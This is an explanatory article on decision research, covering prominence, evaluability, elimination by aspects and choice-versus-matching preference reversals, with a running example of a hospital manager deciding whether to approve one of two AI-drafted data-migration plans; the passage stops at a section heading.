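# Prominence and evaluability: which attributes people keep and which they drop when they simplify a decision

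## What does it mean for an attribute to be dropped from a decision?

Prominence and evaluability are two ideas from decision research that help predict which features of the options still influence a decision after people have simplified it. The prominence effect is that people give the feature they consider most important more weight when they pick an option than when they work out an exact trade-off. Evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad, and by how much. A feature that is hard to evaluate has little influence when a person sees one option alone. Psychologists developed these ideas in experiments where people judged options such as baseball players, job applicants and CD changers. The ideas also apply when someone has to decide whether to approve an AI system's plan, which may be fast and cheap but carry a small chance of something very bad.

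In decision research, an attribute is a feature on which options differ, such as cost, duration or chance of failure. Tversky (1969) observed in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that options such as cars, jobs and bets usually differ on several attributes at once. When no option is best on all of them, the person choosing faces a trade-off, giving up something on one attribute to gain on another.

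Suppose a hospital has to move its patient records to a new system, and an AI has written two plans.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5 days | 9 days |
| Cost | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Chance of permanent data loss | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose losing the records would cost the hospital $50 million. Multiplying that sum by the chance of loss gives an expected loss of $50,000 for Plan A and $5,000 for Plan B. Adding each plan's price brings the total expected cost to $70,000 for A and $35,000 for B. B is the better plan unless the four extra days are worth more than $35,000 to the hospital, or $8,750 a day.

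Without the bottom row, Plan A is both quicker and cheaper, so it is the better choice no matter how many dollars the hospital thinks a day is worth. Dropping the loss attribute reverses the answer and makes a hard decision easy by removing the trade-off.

Walasek and Brown (2023) would object to the arithmetic. They argue that no universal value scale exists, and that people can compare options only by reference to particular values, which may reflect their goals or current state. If they are right, a hospital manager may have no dollar figure for lost records. A rough figure would be enough in this example, because if the extra days cost nothing, B is the better option for any loss above about $11 million. But a manager who thinks that no dollar figure can represent the loss needs a standard other than the expected total.

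### Rules for combining attributes

The calculation above follows a compensatory rule, in which a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, trained people to apply one such rule, and several simpler ones, to sets of job candidates. Under this weighted additive rule, a person multiplies each of a candidate's ratings by the attribute's importance, adds the products and chooses the candidate with the highest sum.

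The lexicographic rule takes much less work. The person finds the most important attribute, picks the candidate who is best on it, and looks at the next attribute only to break a tie. Elimination by aspects also starts with the most important attribute, but the person removes every candidate whose rating falls below a cutoff, the minimum acceptable value. The person then does the same with the second most important attribute, and so on until one candidate remains.

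An example problem in Bettman and colleagues' paper shows how much the results of these rules can differ. The columns run from the most important attribute to the least.

| | Experience | Motivation | Leadership | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weight | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cutoff | 6 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Candidate 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Candidate 2 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Candidate 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

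The weighted sums are 112, 93 and 67, so Candidate 1 wins. Candidate 1 also wins under the lexicographic rule, on experience alone. Candidate 2 wins under elimination by aspects. The experience cutoff removes Candidate 3, the motivation cutoff removes nobody, and the leadership cutoff removes Candidate 1, who misses it by one point. Candidate 2 scores 3 on creativity, below the required 6, but the process ends before creativity is considered.

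Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects in 1972. In his version, the order in which people consider attributes depends partly on chance. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) set out this version formally in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*. An aspect is either a plain feature, such as a color, or a threshold, such as a price limit, and each aspect has a weight. At every stage, one aspect is selected with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the remaining aspects, and the person eliminates all options that lack it. An aspect that every remaining option has cannot separate them, so it does not affect the choice.

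Suppose the hospital manager cares about three aspects: finishing within a week (weight 1), costing under $25,000 (weight 1), and a chance of data loss below 1 in 5,000 (weight 3). Plan A has the first two and Plan B has only the third. The manager picks B with probability 3/(1 + 1 + 3), or 60%. The other 40% of the time, the manager picks A and the risk of data loss has no influence on the choice, even though it has more weight than the other two aspects combined. Tversky thought that the order of the aspects is settled on any one occasion and determines the choice, and that the probabilities reflect changes in the person's state of mind between occasions. The same manager could therefore decide by data loss one day and drop it another day.

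The theory also handles near-duplicates, which many other models of choice get wrong. In an example Kohli and Jedidi take from the economist Gérard Debreu, someone slightly prefers a recording of a Beethoven symphony to one of a Debussy suite, and then a second, equally good recording of the same symphony appears. Under elimination by aspects, the choice is still mainly between the composers. The Debussy recording keeps a probability of almost one half and becomes the most likely single purchase, because the two Beethoven recordings split the rest.

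Slovic (1974), in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, reports Tversky's explanation that people decide this way because the procedure is easy to apply and justify. A car buyer who insists on an automatic transmission, and then on a $4,000 limit, doesn't have to work out how many dollars an automatic transmission is worth.

Dropping attributes saves more effort as the problem grows. With twelve plans and eight attributes, a weighted sum uses all 96 figures, whereas the lexicographic rule uses twelve if there is no tie. People simplify more as the number of options and attributes grows. In *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, Johnson and Meyer (1984) found that people choosing apartments changed their use of attributes with the number of apartments, much as theory predicted.

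Simplifying is often sensible. In computer simulations reported in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986), some shortcuts were nearly as accurate as a full calculation and took much less effort, and several were more accurate under time pressure. No single shortcut did well in every situation. Most are poorly suited to the hospital case, because nearly all of the difference between the plans is in one attribute, and the other two attributes favor the opposite choice.

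### Three meanings of "dropped"

An attribute may have no effect on a decision because the options tie on it or because the person does not care about it. Neither case counts as dropping. The remaining cases are of three kinds, and any of them can lead the hospital manager to approve Plan A.

The manager may never look at the attribute. Someone who applies the lexicographic rule and starts with cost reads one row of the table and stops. Researchers can observe this fairly directly. Bettman and colleagues had people open each piece of information on a computer, which logged the sequence. Researchers can tell from such a log that a person never opened a figure, but not whether someone who opened it then used it.

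People can also study a disaster closely while ignoring its probability. Payne and colleagues describe a shortcut called maximin, in which a person ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of either hospital plan is losing the records. Plan A costs $10,000 less, so a manager who considers only the worst case picks it, even though it is the riskier plan.

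Alternatively, the manager may read the attribute but give it no weight. A loose cutoff is enough to cause this. If the manager requires only that the chance of data loss be below 1 in 500, both plans pass, so the tenfold difference between them doesn't affect the choice, and the manager decides on price or duration.

Less obviously, the manager may give an attribute zero weight when they understand the figure but cannot tell whether it is good. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the example of a traveler in a foreign country who learns that a hotel room costs $50 a night. The traveler understands the price but, without some idea of local hotel prices, cannot tell whether the room is a bargain. The traveler lacks reference information, which is the knowledge of an attribute's average, best, worst or usual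 values that makes a single value meaningful.

How much this matters depends on whether a person sees one option or several. In joint evaluation a person judges two or more options side by side, while in separate evaluation a person judges one option without seeing the others. A manager who has both hospital plans can see, without any background knowledge, that A is ten times as likely as B to destroy the records. A manager who receives only Plan A has to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is alarming or routine. Hsee and colleagues support their account with experiments on job applicants and consumer products. It implies that a manager who sees only Plan A and has no reference information would judge its 1 in 1,000 risk about as favorably as a similar manager who sees only Plan B would judge its 1 in 10,000 risk.

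They treat the two modes as ends of a continuum. A house hunter who sees one house at a time still remembers the last one, and a manager who rejected a plan last month can compare this month's plan with it.

The last possibility is that the manager gives the attribute some weight, but less than the manager would endorse on reflection. This is the hardest case to establish because it requires a standard for the right weight. One standard comes from asking for the preference in a different way. In a choice task a person picks one of the options, while in a matching task they fill in a missing value so that two options become equally good. Slovic described two baseball players by their batting averages and home runs, left one number blank, and asked what it would have to be for the players to be equally valuable to their teams.

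A matching task could leave Plan B's price blank for the hospital's manager to fill in. A manager who accepts the $50 million figure and puts no value on the extra days should write $65,000, which brings both totals to $70,000. If the same manager then picks Plan A when Plan B costs only $30,000, the risk of data loss counted for less in the choice than in the matching task.

Underweighting an attribute can change the decision even if its weight stays above zero. If each day of work costs the hospital $5,000, Plan B's lead shrinks from $35,000 to $15,000, and a manager who gives data loss less than two thirds of its proper weight chooses Plan A.

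Slovic found that when people chose between options they had earlier made equal in value, most took the one that was better on the more important attribute. He suggested that relying on easily justified attributes could lead people to neglect other important ones and so reject the better option, though he acknowledged that this went beyond his data. As an example from industry, he cited Zero Defects, a program adopted by more than 12,000 firms that urged employees to do each job right the first time. In many of these firms, quality improved but productivity fell, production deadlines slipped and the amount of scrap rose. A high percentage of the firms abandoned the program. Their managers almost certainly knew about the deadlines, but seem to have given them less weight than they later wanted to, after experiencing the results.

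If the manager writes $65,000 and then picks Plan A, the safest conclusion is that at least one of the two answers misstates what the manager values. The gap between matching and choice does not by itself show which answer is wrong. Slovic mentions critics who complained that matching, which asks people to fill in a blank, is difficult and gives them little reason to think carefully.

### Importance, salience and evaluability

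Much confusion about dropped attributes comes from treating three separate properties as one. Importance is how much a person cares about an attribute, which Slovic measured by asking people to divide 100 points between two attributes. The prominent attribute is the one people consider more important in a given decision.

Visual salience is how strongly an attribute catches the eye. A figure in bold red type at the top of a page is salient whether or not it matters. The literature does not always distinguish salience from prominence. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, a paper on the prominence effect, uses "prominent" to mean "most important or salient", while Evangelidis, in *Preference Construction under Prominence*, uses prominence to mean only relative importance. The narrower sense is more useful because moving a row in a table can change how salient it is without changing how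 much the reader cares about it.

Evaluability is a separate property: how easily someone can tell how good or bad a particular value is. Hsee and colleagues assume throughout their analysis that people care about the attribute and know which direction is better. Evaluability depends on the reader as much as on the attribute. A score on the GMAT, the admission test for business schools, is easy to evaluate for someone who knows how the scores are distributed and hard for everyone else. Similarly, a hospital manager might rank data loss above everything else, find "1 in 1,000" in bold at the top of the plan, and still not know whether to worry, while an engineer who has moved the records of fifty hospitals would know immediately.

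## Why does the most important attribute count for more in a choice?

Most theories of choice assume procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should give the same ranking of options. If it holds, someone who has made two baseball players equal in a matching task has no reason to favor either when later choosing between them. Over a large group, the choices would split about evenly.

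Slovic tested that prediction in four experiments, which he reported in 1974 and published in a journal in 1975. In the largest, 101 students at the University of Oregon did the matching task for ten pairs of options, including tires, routes to work and job applicants. In one pair, the first option was a gift package of $10 in cash and a book of coupons worth $32, and the second was a package of $20 in cash and coupons worth $18. Each student supplied one of the four numbers. Later in the same session, the students chose one option from every pair they had equated.

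In 78% of these choices, the students took the option that was better on the attribute they rated as more important. The figure was 88% for the gift packages and 64% for a pair of athletes described by their chin-ups and sit-ups. On average, students gave the more important attribute 73 out of 100 points for the gifts and 58 for the athletes. Across the ten pairs, students tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute more often when the gap in importance was bigger, though the relationship was loose (the rank correlation was 0.52). When the students chose again a week later, they gave the same answer 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

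The students rated importance a week after their first choices, so some may have fitted their ratings to those choices. An experiment with 41 students at the University of Michigan avoids this problem because Slovic assumed from the start that batting average matters more than home runs. In a pilot survey, 12 of 14 people agreed. The students equated two players, then ranked them three weeks later and again a week after that. They also did many other tasks, which made it hard to remember earlier answers. Twenty-two students put the player with the better batting average ahead both times, six put the home-run hitter ahead both times, and 13 switched. Random ranking would have put about ten students in each of the two consistent groups.

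To find equally good options more carefully, Slovic also trained 14 smokers to draw curves through combinations of cash and cigarettes that they valued equally, with part of their pay depending on the curves. A few days later they chose between pairs of points from their own curves, knowing that they would receive their choice from one pair. Slovic set aside five smokers whose curves were inconsistent. Of the other nine, five showed a significant lean toward the bundle with more money, and one leaned just as firmly toward cigarettes. The lean toward the important attribute is therefore common but not universal.

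### Breaking ties or changing the weights?

These results could simply reflect tie-breaking. Someone with two equally good options has to choose somehow, and it is sensible to take the one that is better on the more important attribute. The person loses nothing by doing so, because they have said the options are equal. If people do this only to break ties, the habit hardly matters in practice, since real options are seldom exactly equal.

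The habit of choosing by the more important attribute is strong. Slovic told 11 staff members at his research institute to imagine two typists, one faster and the other neater, whose advantages canceled exactly. Ten picked the neater typist. Nobody had filled in a number to make the typists equal, so careless matching could not have produced this preference. Slovic then interviewed six more employees. One refused to choose and proposed a coin flip, and the other five picked the neater typist. One of the five kept trying to break the tie, for example by supposing that a neat typist would also be more imaginative, until Slovic pointed out that this only widened an advantage he had defined as balanced.

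Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, gave the choice task to one group and the matching task to another, so nobody chose between options they had just made equal. One of their six problems concerned two programs for reducing traffic deaths in Israel.

| | Deaths per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Program X | 500 | $55 million |
| Program Y | 570 | $12 million |

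In the choice group, 67% picked Program X. Suppose someone in the matching task fills in $26 million as the cost of Program X. That person thinks X at $26 million is as good as Y, and so should prefer Y when X costs $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favored Program X.

Tie-breaking cannot explain such a gap. Nearly two thirds of people would have to find the programs equally good at the prices in the table. Most people who were asked to fill in the blank would then have written about $55 million, but they did not.

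The gap was in the same direction in the other problems, though not always as wide. When people chose between two candidates for a job as a production engineer, 65% took the one with more technical knowledge over the one with better human relations. About a third of the matching answers favored the same candidate. Participants read in the job description that technical knowledge was more important, so here they did not have to decide which attribute was prominent.

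Another problem involved two profit-sharing plans. Plan X paid $2,000 after one year and $2,000 after four years, while Plan Y paid $1,000 after one year and $4,000 after four. Choosing X over Y means getting an extra $1,000 early but losing $2,000 three years later, which amounts to turning down a return of about 26% a year. In the choice group, 59% chose Plan X, while 46% of the answers in the matching group implied a preference for it.

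### The contingent weighting model

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic explained the gap with a model in which the weights of the attributes depend on the task. Call the prominent attribute 1 and the secondary attribute 2. A person's score for an option is

score = α · f(x₁) + β · g(x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the option's values on the two attributes, f and g turn those values into units of worth, and α and β are weights. The functions f and g are the same in both tasks, but the weights may differ. The secondary attribute's relative weight is β/α, and the ratio θ compares this relative weight in the two tasks:

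θ = (β/α in choice) ÷ (β/α in matching)

If θ is 1, people give each attribute the same weight in both tasks, and procedure invariance holds. If θ is 0, people ignore the secondary attribute when choosing and follow the lexicographic rule, picking whichever option is best on the prominent attribute. The prominence effect corresponds to values of θ below 1.

The estimate of θ for the traffic problem was 0.19. Program X costs $43 million more than Program Y and saves 70 more lives, or about $614,000 per life. A hypothetical respondent who values a life at $200,000 would value the 70 lives at $14 million. This is much less than $43 million, so the respondent prefers Y, and in the matching task would set the cost of X at $26 million ($12 million plus $14 million). In a choice, cost has only 0.19 times the relative weight it has in matching. The extra $43 million then counts as about $8 million,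 which is less than the $14 million benefit, so the respondent picks X.

With θ at 0.19, respondents choose Program X if they value a life at more than about $117,000. In matching, they favor X only if they value a life at more than $614,000. Respondents whose value lies between these two figures therefore favor Y in matching and X in choice. Outside that range, respondents favor the same program in both tasks despite the change in weights, so a person can be subject to the prominence effect without reversing a preference.

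The model also shows how the hospital manager could write $65,000 for Plan B's price and then pick Plan A. Plan B lowers the expected loss by $45,000 and costs $10,000 more. Suppose the manager puts no value on the extra days and treats price as the prominent attribute. If θ were as low as in the traffic problem, the $45,000 would count as $8,550 in a choice, and the manager would pick Plan A to save $10,000. If data loss were the prominent attribute, the $10,000 would count as $1,900, making Plan B even more attractive. A θ from Israeli traffic policy may not fit a hospital, but the direction of the effect depends only on which attribute the manager considers more important.

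### Does the chooser need a reason?

Slovic's explanation, which Tversky had already given for elimination by aspects, was that people choose in ways that are easy to justify. A choice means rejecting something, and "this program saves more lives" is a good reason for rejecting the alternative. "The extra lives cost more than I think they are worth" is much harder to say aloud. Someone who fills in a blank rejects nothing, so Slovic suspected that people need a justification only when they choose.

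The typist experiment offers some support for this. One participant preferred the neater typist because other people would see the quality of a document but would not know how quickly it was typed. However, Slovic asked participants to explain their choices only afterward, and they did not know that he would. If they were looking for a justification while choosing, it was mainly one that would satisfy themselves. They may also have chosen on other grounds and thought of these reasons later.

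*Beyond Preference Reversal* (Li and Hsee, 2019) provides better evidence that justification affects weights. Li and Hsee call an attribute justifiable if people believe they should base their decisions on it. Some attributes are easy to judge but hard to justify using, such as whether a job candidate belongs to a minority that suffers discrimination. In their experiments, such an attribute had more effect when people saw one candidate alone than when they compared two. Direct comparison seems to make people rely more on the attributes they think they should use. Li and Hsee did not compare choice with matching, so their result makes Slovic's explanation more plausible but does not test it directly.

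### Does the answer have to fit the question?

A rival explanation puts the cause in the matching task. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) had people predict companies' market value and students' course grades, and found that an attribute has more weight when it matches the scale on which people answer, an effect called scale compatibility. In the traffic problem, a person who has to answer in dollars may focus more on the dollar amounts given, and so give cost more weight than in a choice.

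Scale compatibility may have widened the gap in some problems, but it cannot fully explain why Slovic's students tended to favor the more important attribute. He varied which value was left blank across four groups, so some students answered in units of the more important attribute and others in units of the less important one. If only compatibility with the response scale mattered, the important attribute would have gained weight in the matching task about as often as it lost weight. Yet the students tended to favor the important attribute in all ten pairs. The typist experiment is even harder to explain this way because it involved no response scale.

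Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, compared this idea with another. They proposed that choice, a qualitative task because the answer is a name rather than a number, leads people to a qualitative strategy, such as taking the option that is better on the most important attribute. Matching requires a number, so it leads people to think about amounts and rates of exchange. If this is right, any task with a numerical answer should reduce the weight people give the most important attribute, even when the answer is not in either attribute's units.

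Montgomery, Gärling and colleagues (1990), in *Preference Judgments and Choice*, had already compared choices with a numerical task of this kind. They gave 80 psychology students eight problems, three of them based on those of Tversky, Sattath and Slovic. One group chose between the two options. A second group rated how good each option was from 0 to 100 with both options in view, and a third rated each option on a separate page. One problem didn't work as intended because the students cared more about delicious food than about large portions, even though they were supposed to be choosing for a hungry person. In the other seven, the option that was better on the more important attribute was chosen 70% of the time. It was rated higher in 60% of the side-by-side ratings and 53% of the separate ratings, with ties counted as half.

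Strategy compatibility predicts this ordering, but the evidence is thin. The difference between choices and side-by-side ratings fell just short of statistical significance. Only the traffic problem showed a significant effect on its own, and that was because separate ratings favored the program with fewer casualties less often (58%) than the other responses did. Side-by-side ratings favored it almost as often (83%) as choices did (85%).

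Montgomery and colleagues concluded instead that people who have to choose see a bigger difference on the important attribute, and do not simply ignore the other one. Their students had also rated how far each value, such as a price or a skill score, helped or hindered what they wanted to attain, on a scale from −6 to +6. The two options' ratings on the important attribute were 4.6 points apart in the choice group and 1.1 points apart in the group that saw each option alone. Once the researchers allowed for these ratings, the type of task no longer had a significant effect.

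That conclusion fits the separate ratings better than the side-by-side ones. Students who rated two options together saw a difference of 4.4 points on the important attribute, nearly the same as students who chose, so a change in how students saw that attribute can explain little of the gap between 60% and 70%. The students who chose also rated the values after reading that they had to choose, so some may have decided first and then rated the values to fit their decision.

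### Telling options apart or making them equal

Fischer and colleagues (1999), in *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, proposed that the most important attribute has more weight when the goal of a task is to differentiate options than when it is to equate them. Choosing requires people to tell the options apart, and a large difference on the most important attribute is a natural place to start. In matching, people have to make the options equal, so they attend to how much of one attribute would compensate for the other. Fischer and colleagues found the effect in tasks other than ordinary choice and matching.

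This account covers more cases than strategy compatibility, since people can also use a numerical task to separate options. It is compatible with the explanation that people need to justify their choice, because someone who has to tell two options apart probably looks for a difference that seems like a good reason, and the most important attribute usually supplies one. The two explanations make the same predictions in the classic problems. They would make different predictions in a task where people have to separate the options but don't need to justify the result, even to themselves, and such a task is hard to construct.

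### Do the weights change at all?

All of these explanations can be stated as changes in the weights people give the attributes. Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, argued that the task can instead change how people combine the attributes. Some students at Berkeley rated how attractive gambles were from 0 to 80, and others stated the most they would pay to play each one. Each gamble offered a chance of winning some amount and otherwise nothing.

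The two groups ranked the gambles differently. In one version of the experiment, a 94% chance of $3 received an average rating of 55, and a 5% chance of $56.70 received 42. But the average price was higher for the second gamble, at $3.12 compared with $2.03 for the first. Both gambles have expected winnings of about $2.80.

Mellers and colleagues found that the prices resembled products of chance and prize. A better chance of winning raised the price a lot if the prize was large and very little if it was small. The ratings were more like sums, because the same improvement in the chance of winning added roughly the same number of points whatever the prize.

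Tversky, Sattath and Slovic had also applied contingent weighting to prices and ratings, assuming that people multiply chance and prize in both tasks but weight them differently in each. If only the weights differed, a step up in probability that counted twice as much as another step in the prices would also count twice as much in the ratings. Mellers and colleagues showed that these ratios differed between the tasks. For some pairs of steps, the one that counted for less in the prices even counted for more in the ratings.

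Mellers and colleagues also found that when they included gambles with prizes at or near zero, the share of students whose ratings looked like probability multiplied by prize rose from 21% to 63%. Adding the two gives absurd results for such gambles, since a 94% chance of winning nothing is rated higher because of the 94%. The students were still giving attractiveness ratings, so the response scale cannot explain the change.

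These experiments do not compare choice with matching, and Mellers and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested every implication of contingent weighting. But the results raise a doubt about what θ measures. A value of 0.19 would mean that a typical chooser gives cost about a fifth of its usual weight. The 67% choosing Program X could equally come from a mixture of two groups. If 66% of people ignored cost entirely and the other 34% weighed it exactly as in matching, everyone in the first group and 4% of the second would choose X, which again totals 67%.

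Someone who wants cost to count in the decision can change people's minds with a large enough cost difference if everyone discounts cost, but people who have dropped cost altogether will pick X at any price. Researchers could separate these cases by raising the price of X in steps and seeing whether support for it falls steadily or levels off.

### Later tests and limits

Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, applied Slovic's method to decisions about who should receive medical help. They asked Swedish participants to make two projects equally attractive, for instance by filling in how many adults one project must treat to be as good as another that treats 100 children. At least a month later, 150 of them chose between the projects they had matched. The researchers encouraged anyone who found two projects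 equally attractive to decide by flipping a coin or throwing a die.

In the matching task, 88% of the full sample valued men and women equally, yet 85% of those who later chose picked the project that treated women. Most of these choices were between projects that helped equal numbers of people, so gender served only to break a tie. A more demanding test involves people who had already given the prominent attribute extra weight. Some participants valued a child's life above an adult's, and so had matched a project that treated fewer children with one that treated more adults. When they had to choose between the two, 73% picked the project that treated children. In a second study, with 435 Americans, the figure was 83%.

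The tendency was much weaker when one project carried a small risk of a deadly side effect. Among participants who had already valued the risk-free project more highly in matching, 59% chose it in each study, though the group in the first study was small enough that this could have been chance. Safety therefore did not automatically dominate the choice, even when the possible harm was death.

One result did not replicate. In the first study, 79% of participants chose a project for patients who would certainly die without treatment over an equally effective one for patients who had a 30% chance of surviving untreated. In the second study, only 46% did. Participants in the second study were American, chose immediately after matching, and saw the problems in random order, and any of these differences may have mattered. An attribute that seems certain to be prominent in one setting can turn out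 not to be in another.

Erlandsson and colleagues had the same people first make two options equally attractive and then choose between them. This design shows that Slovic's finding, that people tend to choose the option that is better on the more important attribute, extends to moral decisions, but it cannot show how large the effect is when options are far from equal. The design of Tversky, Sattath and Slovic still provides better evidence on that.

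Evangelidis found conditions in which people stop relying on the prominent attribute, including when they doubt the figures for it. People deciding how much aid to send after a disaster regard the number of survivors as more important than the number of deaths, since survivors will receive the aid. Yet the amounts they gave depended on the number of deaths, not the number of survivors. Evangelidis attributed this to donors trusting the death counts more than the estimates of how many people a disaster had affected.

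The other condition is the presence of certain extra options. Evangelidis found that an option strong on the prominent attribute could lose support when the set also contained an option clearly better or worse than one of the others, or a compromise between them. People then seem to decide by how the options relate to each other. The classic problems offered only two options, neither better on every attribute, so they may overstate how much prominence matters in a longer and more varied list.

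### Which answer is wrong?

In the traffic problem, roughly two thirds of the choice group accepted a price of $614,000 for each extra life saved, and almost nobody in the matching group did. If the two groups were alike, their answers cannot both reflect what people think a life is worth.

There is a good case that the error lies in how people choose. A person can choose Program X after reading only the number of deaths, but filling in a missing cost sensibly requires considering both attributes. A person who ignores cost would pick X even if it cost $50 billion, which very few people would defend. The profit-sharing problem also supports this view, since many people who turn down 26% a year would presumably be glad to earn it on their savings.

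However, the results of matching depend on how the matching is done, so it evidently violates procedure invariance even without any comparison with choice. Erlandsson and colleagues had some participants fill in a number of patients and others a survival rate. In the side-effect problem, about 52% of those who filled in the number of patients valued the risk-free project more highly, compared with 68% and 78% in the two groups that filled in survival rates. In another problem, about the total number of patients needing treatment, the majority preference reversed depending on which blank participants filled in, and the researchers left that problem out of their analysis. Five of Slovic's 14 smokers overvalued whichever bundle he gave them as a starting point.

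A matching answer can also hide a preference. Someone who writes that 100 men are worth 100 women may sincerely hold that principle but not always follow it, or may want to avoid looking prejudiced. If so, their later choice of the women's project is better evidence of what they want, though not necessarily of what they would endorse.

Neither choosing nor filling in the blank is the right standard in every case. For the traffic programs, a reasonable check is to tell the person that Program X saves 70 more lives at about $614,000 each and ask whether they still want it. If they do, they have reason to revise the $26 million they would have written in the blank, and if not, to revise their choice. In the hospital case, a manager who accepts the $50 million figure and puts no value on the extra days has already answered the question, so picking Plan A is a mistake.

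## What makes an attribute easy or hard to evaluate?

In the traffic problem, everyone saw both programs. Choice and matching are both forms of joint evaluation, so the prominence effect doesn't show how people evaluate a single option when they have to accept it, reject it or put a price on it.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, used evaluability to predict how judgments of options seen one at a time (separate evaluation) would differ from side-by-side comparisons (joint evaluation). Suppose one option is better on an attribute that is hard to evaluate alone, and the other is better on an attribute that is easy to evaluate alone. The hard attribute should have less influence in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation, and the easy attribute should have more. If preferences reverse, people should favor the option that is better on the hard attribute when they see both, and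 the other option when they see one at a time.

### From a flat line to a slope

Hsee and colleagues argue that the way people's average opinion changes with an attribute's value depends on what they know about the attribute. In their example, two business-school applicants scored 610 and 590 on the GMAT, and each assessor sees only one of them.

Assessors who know only that higher is better cannot tell whether either score is good. Their ratings may vary widely, but the average rating is neutral for both applicants, so the line is flat. Assessors who also know the average score can sort applicants into good and bad, so the line becomes a step. If the average score is 600, the applicant with 610 looks good and the one with 590 looks bad. If it is 500, both look equally good.

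Assessors who know the best and worst possible scores can judge where any score falls between them, so their ratings rise as scores improve instead of staying flat. A 20-point difference affects ratings more when scores run from 550 to 650, where it covers a fifth of the range, than when they run from 400 to 800, where it covers a twentieth.

These shapes are simplifications. Someone who has never heard of the GMAT knows from other tests that zero must be a bad score, so the line is rarely quite flat. Someone who knows that the average is 600 will assume that 601 is barely better and 700 much better, so the step becomes an S-shaped curve. Attributes with only two possible values are a special case, because anyone who sees one value knows whether it is the better or the worse. For example, an accountant either has a license or does not, and a vase is either whole or broken.

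Hsee and colleagues tested the three shapes on 294 students, who imagined working in a university admissions office and rating a foreign applicant named Jane. Jane had taken an invented test, the Academic Potential Exam. All the students read that the exam was a good measure of potential to succeed in college and that higher scores were better. Some learned nothing else about the scores, some learned that the average was 1,250, and some learned that the worst score was 1,100 and the best 1,400. Each student saw one of four scores for Jane and rated her potential from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good).

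| What the students knew | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the distribution | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no reference information rated the lowest and highest scores 0.7 points apart, a gap small enough to be chance. Students told only the average rated them 2.3 points apart. About three quarters of that gap lay between 1,200 and 1,300, the scores on either side of the average, and these students did not reliably distinguish 1,100 from 1,200 or 1,300 from 1,400. Students told the range rated the lowest and highest scores 5.3 points apart, and their ratings differed reliably between every pair of scores.

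Reference information lowered the rating of the worst score by two points and raised that of the best score by two and a half. Without it, people therefore rate an option with a poor value on a hard-to-evaluate attribute higher, and one with a good value lower, than they otherwise would. In the hospital case, the lack of reference information favors Plan A.

The kind of reference information also matters. A manager who learns that a typical move has a 1 in 3,000 chance of data loss can tell that Plan A is riskier than typical and Plan B is safer. If the typical chance is 1 in 50,000, both plans are riskier than typical, and managers who each see only one plan may judge them about equally harshly.

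### How a preference reverses

Hsee asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine hiring a programmer who would use a language called KY. Both candidates were new graduates of the students' own university. One had written 70 KY programs in the last two years and had a grade point average (GPA) of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had a GPA of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one, and they named a salary for each candidate they saw.

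| | 70 programs, GPA 3.0 | 10 programs, GPA 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Students who saw one candidate also rated how well they could judge each attribute, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). The average was 3.7 for GPA and 2.1 for experience with KY. Someone who saw only the first candidate could tell that a GPA of 3.0 was mediocre, but not that 70 programs was a lot. Students who saw both candidates gave the first a salary $6,400 higher, and the other a salary $1,500 lower, than students who saw only one.

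Hsee found the same pattern when 116 students imagined shopping for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, while the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. Students who saw both would pay about $27 for the bigger dictionary and $19 for the newer-looking one. Students who saw only one would pay about $20 for the bigger dictionary and $24 for the newer-looking one. Few students know how many entries a music dictionary should have, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect.

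In both experiments, the shift between the two modes was far too large to be chance, but one half of each reversal was uncertain. Students who saw both programmers did not reliably favor the more experienced one, and students who saw one dictionary did not reliably pay more for the newer-looking one (p was about 0.1 in each case).

In 1992, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White first showed that people's preferences can reverse depending on whether they judge options together or one at a time. The options were settlements of a dispute with a neighbor. Side by side, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Evaluability is one possible explanation. Hsee and colleagues think that people find it hard to say whether $600 is a good settlement without a comparison, but easy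 to see that the neighbor is getting more.

Bazerman and two other colleagues later proposed instead that people want equal treatment but think they should take the larger sum, and that judging one settlement at a time leaves them freer to choose what they want. This resembles Li and Hsee's finding that comparison favors attributes people consider justifiable. Hsee and colleagues accept that the proposal may explain the neighbor study, but object that nobody could say in advance whether people think they should use grades or experience when hiring a programmer. A better test is to change only how easy an attribute is to evaluate and see whether the reversal goes away.

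### Switching the reversal off and on

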